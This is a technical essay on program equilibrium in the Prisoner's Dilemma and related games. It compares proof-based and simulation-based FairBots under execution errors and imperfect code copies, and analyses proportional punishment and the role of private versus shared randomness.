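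The incentive to stop retaliating shrinks quickly as ε rises. At ε = 0.5, CooperateBot's advantage is only about 0.005 points, which a programmer could reasonably ignore.

### Tit for tat has the same weakness

The grounded FairBot inherits this problem from tit for tat. The closest comparison is a repeated game in which the players take turns, since each level of a chain contains one program's reply to the other's last move. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how 26 simple strategies do in such a game when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, both go on defecting until another mistake happens.

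In the main example, two tit-for-tat players scored 104.5 points each, while two players who always tried to cooperate scored 190 each. A player facing tit for tat could raise its score from 104.5 to 176.6 by switching from tit for tat to always trying to cooperate. The grounded FairBot creates the same incentive to stop retaliating.

In that study mistakes go both ways, so a player may also cooperate by accident, and this can end a run of defections. If the same is true of the grounded FairBots, each defects with probability

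δ/(ε + 2δ − 2εδ),

which is about 14% for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, instead of 17%. As ε approaches zero, this probability rises to one half, and the programs do no better than if each had tossed a coin. When errors only turn cooperation into defection, it rises to 1.

A less forgiving policy spreads errors further. If two of Cooper and colleagues' time-step programs play grim trigger with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each defects about 28% of the time, provided the stored results preserve the errors.

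Milder policies recover from errors sooner. Zagorsky and colleagues' Forgiver defects once after a defection and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent did in the meantime. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when errors are possible, every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory must randomize after mutual defection. The player who made the mistake can also help restore cooperation. In a strategy from *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, a player that defects by accident switches to a different rule, and mutual cooperation returns within a few rounds. The original grounded FairBot can't do this because it has no information about its own last move.

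### Errors and proofs

A program that relies on proofs never runs its opponent, so it can't copy an accidental move. But it has to prove a statement about the opponent, and errors may make that statement false.

Take two threshold provers and suppose that the error rate is part of what arithmetic knows about the machine. Let A stand for "the first prover cooperates with probability at least θ" and B for the same statement about the second. If 1−δ is at least θ, then

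□A → B, and □B → A.

This holds because a prover that finds its proof is programmed to cooperate, and does so with probability 1−δ, which is high enough. The rest of the FairBot derivation is unchanged, and Löb's theorem gives "A and B". Both provers therefore find their proofs, and each defects only through its own error, with probability δ.

If 1−δ is below θ, no program on this machine can cooperate with probability θ. The statement each prover tries to prove is then false, so neither finds a proof and both always defect. With θ = 0.99, an error rate of 1% lowers each player's score by 0.02 points, while a rate of 1.1% lowers it by 2 points. Two plain FairBots always defect against each other at any positive error rate.

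The next table compares the methods for δ = 0.01. The last column assumes that simulated runs are reliable and that errors can affect only the final output, for instance when the machine sends the action to the game.

| Two copies of | Chance that each defects, if every run can err | If only the final output can err |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | 17% | 1% |
| Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
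| Threshold prover, θ = 0.95 | 1% | 1% |
| Threshold prover, θ = 0.995 | 100% | 100% |
| Proof-based FairBot | 100% | 100% |

If only the final output can err, every simulation of a copy returns cooperation, so the simulations pass on no errors. For any ε, each grounded FairBot then defects only when its own final output errs, and ε ≤ 2/3 is again enough for deterrence. The provers don't benefit from reliable simulations, because they have to prove a statement about the final output, which can still err.

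A programmer could avoid the problem by having FairBot try to prove instead that the opponent's code would cooperate on a machine that never malfunctions. Two such FairBots defect only 1% of the time, without any threshold. They forgive accidents completely but still punish every deliberate coin toss that can lead to defection, because the toss is in the code. This seems the best way to handle errors if players can trust whoever runs the programs. If each player ran their own program, one of them could deliberately choose a machine that malfunctions often, and the resulting defections would be forgiven.

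A prover's threshold may allow cooperation with another prover but be too strict for a simulator. Suppose a prover and a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 each defect by accident 1% of the time. The FairBot then defects about 1.9% of the time, because it copies most of the prover's errors and adds its own. A prover with θ = 0.98 still cooperates with it. A prover with θ = 0.99 would cooperate with a copy of itself but defects against the FairBot, which nearly always defects in return.

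### Wrong copies of the code

Everything so far assumes that each program receives an exact copy of its opponent's code. A stray space in the copy affects neither a proof nor a simulation, but a missing character may stop the copy from running. If it doesn't run, FairBot finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects. A simulator does whatever its author programmed it to do after a crash.

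The worst case is a copy that runs but behaves differently from the original. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and the first receives DefectBot's code instead of the second's. It finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects. The second FairBot receives the right code and proves that the first would cooperate if it read the second's true code. The second therefore cooperates and gets 0, while the first gets 4.

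FairBot is thus guaranteed against exploitation only if it has a true copy of its opponent and the opponent has a true copy of FairBot. Simulation fails in the same way. When one grounded FairBot receives a wrong copy of the other, the other still simulates it running on the true code. With ε = 0.05, the program that received the wrong copy gets 3.95 on average and the other gets 0.15.

Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, analysed a simpler situation that gives some idea of how accurate the copies have to be. Each player gets a noisy signal of whether the other follows the same code of conduct, cooperates if the signal is "same", and defects if it is "different". Let f be the chance of a false alarm, which is a "different" signal when both players follow the same code. Let g be the chance of a "different" signal when the other player follows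 a different code.

With the payoffs used here, two players who follow the code each get 3 − 2f, because each gains 1 from their own false alarms and loses 3 from the other's. A player who always defects gets 4 − 3g. Following the code is therefore at least as good when

g ≥ 1/3 + 2f/3.

Retaliation can deter defection even when programs often misread their opponents. Without false alarms, a third of defectors must be exposed. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the required share is 40%. Using slightly different payoffs, Block and Levine find that a detection rate of 20% is needed without false alarms, and that 10% is enough if the players meet twice, because a player who plans to cheat in the second round may already face defection in the first.

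A signal that compares codes of conduct treats a different but equally cooperative code as an offence, much as the copy-checker does. A program that instead uses its copy of the opponent's code to predict behaviour raises a false alarm only when an error makes a cooperator look like a defector.

A program that knows its copy may be wrong can take this into account. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give each program a list of possible opponents, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. Their version of FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation for every program on the list. It adds up the probabilities of those that pass, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call the caution parameter. (Unlike θ, α concerns doubt about which program the opponent is. An opponent on the list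 may be entirely deterministic.)

This version is no longer unexploitable. Suppose the list gives FairBot a probability of 90% and DefectBot 10%. With α = 0.8, the program cooperates and gets the worst payoff if the opponent is DefectBot. With α = 0.95, it defects even if the opponent is FairBot. The proofs are sound in both cases, but they can't establish which program on the list is the opponent.

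In experiments with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the lists revealed about the opponent. Except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little, more information generally allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when more successful programs became more common over time.

Duclaux and colleagues also describe when reading the opponent's code becomes useless. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that takes any action they like but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, no threat in a program's code can depend on what the other player actually does. They prove that the only outcomes of equilibria without randomization are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

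If a program tests its opponent on a fixed set of sample inputs, the opponent can pass every test and still defect on any other input. The tests therefore deter defection only if the opponent can't tell them apart from the actual game.

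## Can either method make the punishment proportional to the offence?

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld left open how much to punish an opponent that defects 5% more. The deterrence condition sets only a minimum punishment, which the plain FairBot far exceeds.

A programmer can make FairBot less harsh in two ways. The program can punish every offence with the same fixed probability, which only requires a coin toss in the branch that punishes. Or it can punish with a probability that depends on q, the probability that the opponent defects. This second option requires some information about q, which proofs and simulations provide in different ways.

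### Punishing with a fixed probability

A FairBot could cooperate if it proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defect with probability r. Two copies would still cooperate, because each would find the proof and never reach the random choice. The program punishes with the same probability r for any q above zero. An opponent gains most by always defecting, and r must be at least 1/3 to deter that.

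The coin toss has to happen inside the program. If a player instead tosses the coin beforehand and submits either FairBot or CooperateBot depending on the result, an opponent that reads the submitted code can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without ever being punished.

In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017), Alex Mennen proved a more extreme result for matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and player 1 wins if the choices match. In the ordinary game, each player can secure an even chance of winning by tossing a coin. But modal agents are deterministic, and for any finite set of them, another modal agent beats them all. So no matter how one player randomizes over modal agents, the other can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Programs in the recent framework of Duclaux and colleagues also return a single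 action, so players there can randomize only over which program to submit.

Retaliating with a fixed probability r makes the punishment milder, but not proportional. An opponent that defects with probability q > 0 gets 3 + q − 3r, which rises with q. If r = 0.5, it gets 1.55 by defecting 5% of the time and 2.5 by defecting all the time. An opponent that can't fully cooperate therefore does best by always defecting. If the probability of retaliation is instead proportional to q, p(q) = sq, the opponent gets 3 − (3s − 1)q. When s is above 1/3, this falls as q rises, so the opponent always gains by defecting less.

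The table compares five response functions for an opponent that decides by a coin toss in its own code. This assumes that the provers can analyse that code. The fixed-probability FairBot and the milder simulator are illustrations based on published programs, but are not themselves published designs.

| Program | Probability of punishing | Opponent's payoff at q = 0.05 | At q = 0.1 | At q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
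| Plain FairBot | 1 for any q above 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| FairBot that punishes with probability 0.5 | 0.5 for any q above 0 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| Threshold prover, θ = 0.95 | 0 up to q = 0.05, then 1 | 3.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | 0.95q | 2.91 | 2.82 | 1.15 |
| Milder simulator, ε = 0.05, r = 0.5 | 0.475q | 2.98 | 2.96 | 2.58 |

Only the threshold prover lets an opponent get more than the 3 points it would get by cooperating.

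### Opponents use up any tolerance

The best reply to a threshold prover is to defect with probability 1−θ. This gives the opponent 4−θ and the prover 3θ. With θ = 0.95, the opponent gets 3.05 and the prover 2.85. Two threshold provers cooperate with each other, but they are therefore not a program equilibrium.

The players can reach an equilibrium in which each defects as often as the other's program tolerates. Suppose each program defects with probability 1−θ if it finds its proof, and always defects otherwise. The proof of cooperation by Löb's theorem still works, because each program cooperates with probability θ once it has its proof. If both programs tolerate 5% defection (θ = 0.95), each player gets 3 − 2(1−θ) = 2.9. Neither can do better by switching programs, since defecting less gives up a profit and defecting more triggers the full punishment.

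The threshold that Oesterheld added to PrudentBot creates no such allowance, because it applies only to how the opponent treats DefectBot.

### Copying one run

A grounded FairBot copies its opponent's move from a single simulated run, so it punishes in proportion to q without calculating q. If the opponent's author raises q from 5% to 10%, the chance that the run ends in defection doubles, and so does the chance of punishment. The punishment is proportional only on average, because in any one game the FairBot either cooperates or defects.

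One run also limits what the programmer can choose. The run ends in cooperation or defection, so the programmer can set only two numbers: the probability c of defecting after an observed cooperation, and the probability s of defecting after an observed defection. The response function is then

p(q) = c(1−q) + sq,

which is a straight line whatever the two numbers are. No program that relies on one run can ignore small offences and punish large ones severely.

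The programmer can make the line less steep. If the simulator punishes an observed defection with probability r, its response function becomes (1−ε)rq, and deterrence requires

(1−ε)r ≥ 1/3.

With ε = 0.05, r must be at least 0.351. The repeated-game equivalent is generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player defects.

Milder punishment helps most when programs make errors. If every run can turn cooperation into defection with probability δ, the error calculation from the previous section gives each of two copies a defection rate of

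δ / (1 − (1−δ)(1−ε)r).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 17% if the programs always punish and about 2% if r = 0.5. The milder program raises each player's expected payoff from 2.66 to 2.96. But it gets only 0.48 against an opponent that always defects, while the stricter one gets 0.95. If all other opponents are copies of the player's own program, the milder program still scores higher on average as long as fewer than about 39% of opponents always defect.

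But in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, r is unnecessary. The program could toss its coin first and skip the simulation if the result is to forgive. It would then cooperate outright with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, like a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.525, and the average number of simulations would drop from 19 to 0.9. Since ε already sets how severely a grounded FairBot punishes, a programmer who wants a milder punishment can raise ε instead of adding r.

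A separate r is useful in the time-step programs of Cooper and colleagues, where ε determines which round a program is in and the folk theorem requires all players to use the same small ε. The policy can use its own random number, so a player can choose how severely to punish without changing ε.

### A game in which proportional punishment is too weak

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and loses 3 if punished, so a gentle slope is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which the temptation is larger than the punishment. Player 1 receives $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can be fair and return $4, or be greedy and return nothing.

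| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Suppose that player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, player 1 sends with probability 1−q. Player 2 then gets 6q + 2(1−q) = 2 + 4q on average whenever the money arrives, so its expected payoff is

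(1−q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

For every q between 0 and 1/2, player 2's payoff is above 2, the payoff for always being fair. Player 2 does best at q = 1/4, which yields 2.25. Player 1 then gets 3 on average, which is no better than keeping the money.

Now let player 1 run the program twice, with independent random numbers, and send only if both runs are fair. Player 2's expected payoff becomes

(1−q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

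which equals 2 − 2q²(3−2q) and so never exceeds 2.

To deter player 2, player 1 must keep the money with probability at least 2q/(1+2q). The next table compares this minimum with the probabilities that one and two runs produce.

| q | Minimum needed | One run | Two runs | Player 2's payoff, one run | Player 2's payoff, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 5% | 10% | 2.09 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 25% | 44% | 2.25 | 1.69 |
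| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

One run is more than enough to deter player 2 from always being greedy, but not from being greedy occasionally. If player 2 is greedy with a small probability q, the probability of punishment must be at least about 2q to deter them, because greed gains player 2 $4 and losing the transfer costs only $2. A program that bases its decision on one run observes greed with probability q, so it can't punish with a higher probability than that.

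A general result by Cooper and colleagues uses the same comparison. The total is the change in a player's payoff when that player alone deviates, plus the changes in that player's payoff when each other player separately switches to a punishment. If this total is positive whatever the punishments are, time-step programs with private random numbers can't sustain the outcome. In the trust game the total is 4 − 2 = 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 − 3 = −2, so the result doesn't apply.

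A prover that can analyse player 2's code can make any q above zero unprofitable in this game by sending the money only if it proves that player 2 is certain to be fair. It can even soften the punishment to keeping the money with a fixed probability of two thirds.

### When a simulator can take several samples

In the equilibrium Cooper and colleagues describe, player 2's program outputs "fair" without running another program, so player 1's program can run it twice. Player 2 doesn't need to check on player 1, because sending is already player 1's best reply to a fair player. Player 1's program keeps the two runs independent by giving one the odd entries of its random list and the other the even entries.

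If both players had to simulate each other twice, every simulated program would start two more simulations, and the computation might never end. The time-step method avoids this and runs the opponent in every earlier round, but those runs need not be independent. An opponent can base its decision on a random number that appears in all the shortened lists. It is then greedy in all the simulated rounds or in none, so observing a hundred rounds may be no more informative than observing one.

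Cooper and colleagues sketch a way to take independent samples and still guarantee that the programs halt. Each player draws a time step from a distribution chosen for that player, and a program at step t runs others only at steps before t. The chain of simulations is therefore at most t levels deep, however many samples the program takes. For each step up to a fixed limit, the program takes several samples of every other player, each with fresh random numbers, and for later steps it takes only one. It also checks whether a simulated program that seems to misbehave was punishing another player, by working out what a program following the rules would have done in its place. Cooper and colleagues state a conjecture about which outcomes such programs can sustain, but do not prove it.

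Limiting the samples seems necessary in practice. If a program took k fresh samples of one opponent at every earlier step, and the opponent did the same, a run at step t would require (k+1)ᵗ runs in total. With three samples and ten steps, that is more than a million runs. Storing results would save less work than in the original time-step method, because fresh random numbers lead to different runs.

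Simulators would need only one run if programs returned probabilities instead of actions. A simulator could then read off q, the probability that its opponent defects, and apply any response function its author likes. Cooper and colleagues point out that DiGiovanni and Clifton assumed in a 2023 paper that each program can directly access the probabilities its opponent returns. In another setting, which Duclaux and colleagues mention, each program receives a single number for how similar the two programs are and chooses its probabilities accordingly. Such a program's response can vary smoothly, but it depends on how different the opponent is, which may have little to do with how often the opponent defects.

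### When some greed is part of the agreement

Sometimes the players agree that one of them may misbehave part of the time, and the punishment should apply only to the excess. In another trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 again keeps $3 or sends it. If player 1 sends it, player 2 now either returns $4 and keeps $2, or returns $2 and keeps $4. Player 1 is willing to send the money as long as player 2 keeps $4 no more than half the time.

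The original grounded π-bot can't enforce this limit. If player 1 always sends in equilibrium, its program must send after observing either a greedy run or a charitable one, since both occur. It therefore sends no matter what player 2 does, so player 2 can be greedy all the time.

Time-step programs can enforce a random choice between greed and charity by turning it into a schedule. Player 2 might be greedy in odd rounds and charitable in even ones. Nobody knows in advance which round will be the actual game, so player 2 is greedy in about half of all games. But player 1's program observes the earlier rounds and can detect greed in a round scheduled for charity. Cooper and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium with roughly equal shares of greed and charity.

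A threshold prover can do the same more directly, by sending if it proves that the probability of player 2 being greedy is at most one half. The agreement allows greed up to this threshold, so a player 2 who is greedy with probability exactly one half does nothing wrong.

### A ladder of thresholds

A prover can approximate proportional punishment by looking for several different proofs. For example:

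| Strongest statement it can prove | Probability of defecting | Minimum for deterrence | Opponent's best payoff on this rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| q ≤ 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 2.95 |
| q ≤ 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 2.80 |
| none of these | 0.5 | 0.333 | 2.50 |

The numbers are an illustration, but Mennen published a definition that covers programs of this kind. A "mixed strategy modal agent" chooses among finitely many sets of probabilities for its own actions, depending on which polynomial inequalities, such as "q ≤ 0.1", it can prove about the other players' probabilities. Mennen allows only algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, because arithmetic can always settle inequalities between them. One can therefore still work out a match on the chain of worlds.

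Mennen's equilibria don't use this flexibility. In one proof, each agent plays an agreed strategy if it can prove that all the others do, and otherwise plays an equilibrium of the original game. Departing from the agreement by 1% therefore has the same consequence as abandoning it completely.

The bottom rung of the ladder in the table is FairBot's rule, so two of these programs cooperate for the same reason that two FairBots do. Because each rung covers a range of offences, the opponent still has some reason to defect more within a rung. For instance, it can raise its payoff from 2.51 to 2.80 by defecting 40% of the time instead of 11%. Adding rungs reduces this incentive and needn't multiply the computation, since the program can go through the possible proofs once and note the lowest bound that any of them establishes.

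The ladder helps when programs make execution errors. With an error rate of 1%, no opponent has q = 0, so two plain FairBots always defect and get 1 each. Two ladder programs fall back to the second rung, where each defects about 6% of the time and gets 2.88. This still isn't an equilibrium, because an opponent could deliberately raise its defection rate to 10% and get 2.92. Changing the bottom rung to q ≤ 0.01 fixes this. Two copies then defect only by accident and get 2.98, and an opponent that defected more often would get less.

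### How steep should the ladder be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a similar scale for bargaining. Its two players can read each other's code but disagree about which outcome is fair. If one gives in, the other has a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. If both refuse, they get only what they would have had without an agreement.

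Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair deals only if the other player also gets less than in the fair one. His example is the series (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), where the first number is what the player making the list gets. The other player gets less with each further concession, so they never gain by insisting on more. If the deals become too lopsided, the player making the list stops conceding and accepts the outcome without an agreement.

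If the punisher in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects with probability p(q) = 0.4q when the opponent defects with probability q, both players' payoffs fall as q rises. At q = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the punisher and the opponent get (3, 3), (2.74, 2.98) and (2.48, 2.96). With a slope of exactly one third, the opponent would get 3 for every q.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the penalty should be zero. One proposed a rule under which a player's demands affect only what the other player gets, which wastes less when both are honest. Another objected that a player who loses nothing by hurting you may still do it, out of spite or because of a little noise. The objection seems right for program games, where the punisher rarely knows the opponent's payoffs exactly. The slope should therefore be somewhat above the minimum, by an amount that depends on how much the programmer trusts the payoff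 table.

### Offences of different sizes

An offence can also vary in size without any randomness. Suppose each player divides ten units, and each unit raises either the player's own payoff by 0.1 or the other player's by 0.3. Keeping all ten units corresponds to defecting and keeping none to cooperating. To deter an opponent, a program must keep at least a third as many units as the opponent does.

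A simulator can find exactly how many units a deterministic opponent keeps by running it once. The simulator's policy can then assign any reply to each amount, so the replies no longer have to follow a straight line. A prover needs more preparation. In Mennen's version of modal agents for games with several actions, the programmer writes one formula for each action, so that exactly one formula must hold.

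A natural way to do this is to search for one proof after another and act on the first success, but then the order matters. Suppose that program X keeps nothing if it proves that the opponent keeps nothing. Failing that, it keeps 5 if it proves that the opponent keeps exactly 5, and otherwise it keeps all 10. Program Y follows the same rules but searches for the proof about 5 first. Two copies of X keep nothing and get 3 each. Two copies of Y keep 5 each and get 2. The chain of worlds shows what happens when X meets Y:

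| World | X keeps | Y keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 and later | 10 | 10 |

At world 0 every proof exists, so each program acts on the first one it looks for. As a result, they choose different amounts, and from world 2 on neither can prove anything useful about the other. Both keep everything and get 1, although each would have accepted either of the better outcomes.

The programmers can avoid this without agreeing on an order. If both programs search for a proof that the opponent keeps *at most* 5, instead of exactly 5, X and Y each keep 5. X can't prove that Y keeps nothing, but it can still prove that Y keeps at most 5. The thresholds in a ladder should therefore be upper bounds, as in the earlier table.

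### Can the opponent check the threat?

A punishment with probability 0.5 deters defection but one with probability 0.3 doesn't, so the threatened player has to be able to tell them apart. This may be easy with access to the code. If the punishing branch tosses one fair coin, a short proof shows that the program punishes an observed defection half the time. The proof can cover every possible opponent, but it assumes that the machine's random bits are fair, which the code can't guarantee.

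Simulation is much less informative here. If the opponent runs the punisher against its own cooperative code, it observes cooperation every time, because there is no defection to punish. To see any punishment, it has to run the punisher against another program that defects. Even if the punisher treats that program as it would treat the opponent, a single run can't reveal the probability of punishment. Distinguishing a probability of 0.5 from 0.3 with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 60 runs, and distinguishing 0.35 from one third takes nearly 9,000.

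Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a successful run proves what the simulated program does. That is true of the deterministic programs they study. If a program randomizes, one run proves only what it does with one string of random bits. If the program reads at most ten bits, 1,024 runs cover every case and establish the exact probability of each outcome, but with forty bits the same check would take about a trillion runs.

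## Can an opponent escape punishment by randomizing in private?

A program that simulates its opponent uses different random numbers from the ones the opponent uses in the actual game. The simulator may therefore observe a defection when the opponent cooperates, or the reverse. When several players simulate the same opponent, each uses its own random numbers, so one may observe a defection that another misses.

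In the Prisoner's Dilemma this doesn't matter, because each player's action adds a separate amount to the payoffs. A punishment therefore deters equally well whether or not it falls in the same game as the offence. Cooper and colleagues prove that in all games of this kind, with any number of players, private random numbers are enough to sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their threat point. Problems arise when a punishment works only if several players carry it out together.

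### Three pirates

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. Each can cooperate, defect by running off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if at least two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a fair split, and each pirate gets 9 after fees, whatever the third does.

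One pirate can't enforce the split alone. If nobody defects, the pirate who hires a lawyer just loses one gold piece in fees. If somebody does, that pirate has no money left to pay the lawyer. Pirate 1's payoffs are therefore:

| What pirates 2 and 3 do | Pirate 1 cooperates | Pirate 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 14 |
| One cooperates, one hires a lawyer | 10 | 14 |
| Both hire a lawyer | 9 | 9 |
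| At least one defects | 0 | 14 |

Suppose all three pirates submit time-step programs that cooperate with each other, and each program has only a private list of random numbers. Pirate 1 then switches to a program that finds the first number below ε on its list and defects if the next number is below 0.75.

That number appears in all the shortened lists that another program uses to simulate earlier rounds, so observing more rounds doesn't help. Pirates 2 and 3 each observe her defecting with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what she does in the actual game.

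They could respond by hiring a lawyer. Both observe the defection with probability 9/16, and she then gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, which is 13 on average. Her expected payoff is

9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.

They could also respond by defecting. She still gets 14 whenever she defects. When she cooperates, she gets 10 if neither of the others has observed a defection, and otherwise nothing. This gives

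14 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4 × 1/16 ≈ 10.66.

Both results are better than the 10 she gets by cooperating, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments doesn't help. The same formulas give her payoff for other values of q:

| Pirate 1's probability of defecting | If the others respond with lawyers | If the others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
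| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Punishment by lawyers deters the opponent from defecting with a probability above about 0.88, and punishment by defection deters her from defecting with a probability up to about two thirds. Neither punishment deters her from defecting with a probability between about 0.7 and 0.88.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described this problem from the punishers' side. In one player's simulation, both punishers catch the offender and retaliate together, while in the other's, everybody cooperates. The first player then enters the actual game expecting an ally but punishes alone, because the teamwork in the simulation was "complete fiction". In the pirate example, a pirate who is the only one to hire a lawyer ends up with nothing if pirate 1 defects.

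### Why no program that only simulates can prevent this

Pirate 2 could try to learn more by running pirate 1's program many times with fresh random numbers. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, the pirates can't sustain full cooperation using programs that only run the other players' code and don't threaten to run forever.

It also restricts the programs a simulator may run its opponent against to the submitted programs and others that only simulate. Otherwise, a simulator could learn about its opponent's text indirectly. For example, if the opponent were a grounded FairBot, the simulator could run it against a program that checks the text of whatever program it plays. The FairBot would simulate that program reading the FairBot's own code and copy the result.

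The proof uses the depth of a run, which is the length of its longest chain of nested simulations. A program can measure its depth by running its original version and counting, so a pirate can submit a program that cooperates in runs of depth less than t and defects in the rest. Simulating a run adds a level of depth, so any program that simulates one of these defections has depth at least t+1. A punisher whose run is shallower than that can't observe the defection, however many samples it takes.

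Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose that she defects whenever she reaches it. Defecting in return can't deter her, because she gets 14 at least 3/4 of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. The others therefore have to use lawyers.

Suppose that pirate 3 always observes her defection. If she defects with probability a and pirate 2 observes it with probability b, she gains 4 when she defects and he misses it, and loses 1 whenever he observes it. Deterrence requires

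b ≥ 4a(1−b).

Since a is at least 3/4, b must be at least 3/4 too. So pirate 2 must reach depth t+1 at least 3/4 of the time. But then he could defect in all those runs himself, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t+2 at least 3/4 of the time. This is impossible, because t is the greatest depth she reaches that often.

Independent detection gets worse as the number of punishers grows. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens choose whether to pay their taxes. A dictatorship falls only if all 99 refuse. If each citizen independently observes the change of regime with probability 0.93, the chance that all 99 observe it is less than 0.1%. So if every player's depth follows the kind of distribution that time-step programs produce, the government can profit by choosing dictatorship much of the time.

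Giving the players different distributions might solve this. Suppose the government usually simulates nobody, while the citizens nearly always look exactly one level deep. If the government always chose dictatorship, every citizen would observe it. If it chose dictatorship only in its rare deeper runs, at least one citizen would probably observe it and stop paying. The government would still be a democracy most of the time, and a democracy loses 10 from a single tax evader, while a dictatorship gains only 1. The theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium of this kind, but it is unclear whether simulating programs can achieve it.

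### Shared random numbers

The pirates can solve their problem if all three programs receive the same list of random numbers, for instance from a central party they trust. The number that pirate 1's program uses is then the same for everybody, so pirates 2 and 3 both observe her defecting exactly when she is about to defect, and both hire a lawyer. The exception is the first round, where nobody simulates.

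Pirate 1 could try defecting in only one round. Suppose that the others cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated in earlier rounds, and otherwise hire a lawyer. She gains 4 if her first defection falls in the actual game, and loses at least 1 if it falls in an earlier round. Each round is the actual game with probability ε, so deterrence requires 4ε ≤ 1−ε, or

ε ≤ 1/5.

In this setting each program also has a private list of numbers, which pirate 1 could use to decide when to defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a special command for simulating another program. If the simulated program reads any of its private numbers, the command returns a warning symbol instead of the program's action. Passing the private list on to a further simulation doesn't count as reading it. A program that reads a private number and ignores it still triggers the warning, because no algorithm can always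 determine whether the private numbers affect a program's output.

The other programs have to punish any program that reads a private number, because the command then returns a warning instead of the action. If they ignored the warning, pirate 1's program could read one private number and then always defect, and nobody would ever observe a defection. The command could return the action as well, but the simulators would have to supply the private numbers, so the simulated action would again depend on a different draw from the real one.

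Punishers may also need private random numbers, since in some games the harshest punishment is to act unpredictably. Using these numbers triggers the warning. To avoid punishing them for this, the other programs check the simulated history to see who deviated first.

Players who don't trust anyone to supply the list can create one themselves. Each puts a string of random bits into their program, and the programs combine the strings, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. Nobody can bias the result as long as another player's string is random. The programs then use the combined string to generate a longer list. But a string of limited length can produce only a limited number of rounds, and a program that could detect the last possible round could defect safely in it, because no other program would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this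 very difficult to exploit, but leave the question open.

The players must also agree on which random numbers to use. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of randomness. In a note added to the transcript, Oesterheld wrote that if two programs use different sources, they are back in the situation with private lists.

### Innocent reasons to randomize

Filan thought it would be hard to get players to agree on punishing private randomness. A player might naturally think, "it's my private randomness. It's my choice."

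Oesterheld called this a reasonable point and said that the answer depends on how much harm private randomness can do in the game. If it gives a player no advantage, there may be no need to punish it. But if a thief picks one of 20 resources at random to steal, and the others can stop the theft only by guarding that resource, then any private randomness is "a little bit fishy".

Oesterheld's example of an innocent use of private randomness was choosing a password. If a program has to choose its password with shared random numbers, every other program can predict it and log in. He suggested that the scheme could punish any program that did so. Filan replied that the players might also settle on an equilibrium in which the others do log in, and Oesterheld agreed.

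Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe a case in which a thief can't be punished. Alice can pay a small cost to simulate a robot that acts for Bob. If they cooperate, Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If simulation reveals the robot's exact actions, Alice can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to cooperate. If it reveals only the robot's probabilities, a random password is safe and they can still cooperate. Bob can't deter Alice from stealing because nobody simulates her.

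In other games, hiding the robot's random choices can prevent cooperation. Suppose Alice can lend Bob $100,000 or walk away. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. When simulation reveals the robot's exact action, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and both do better than if she walked away.

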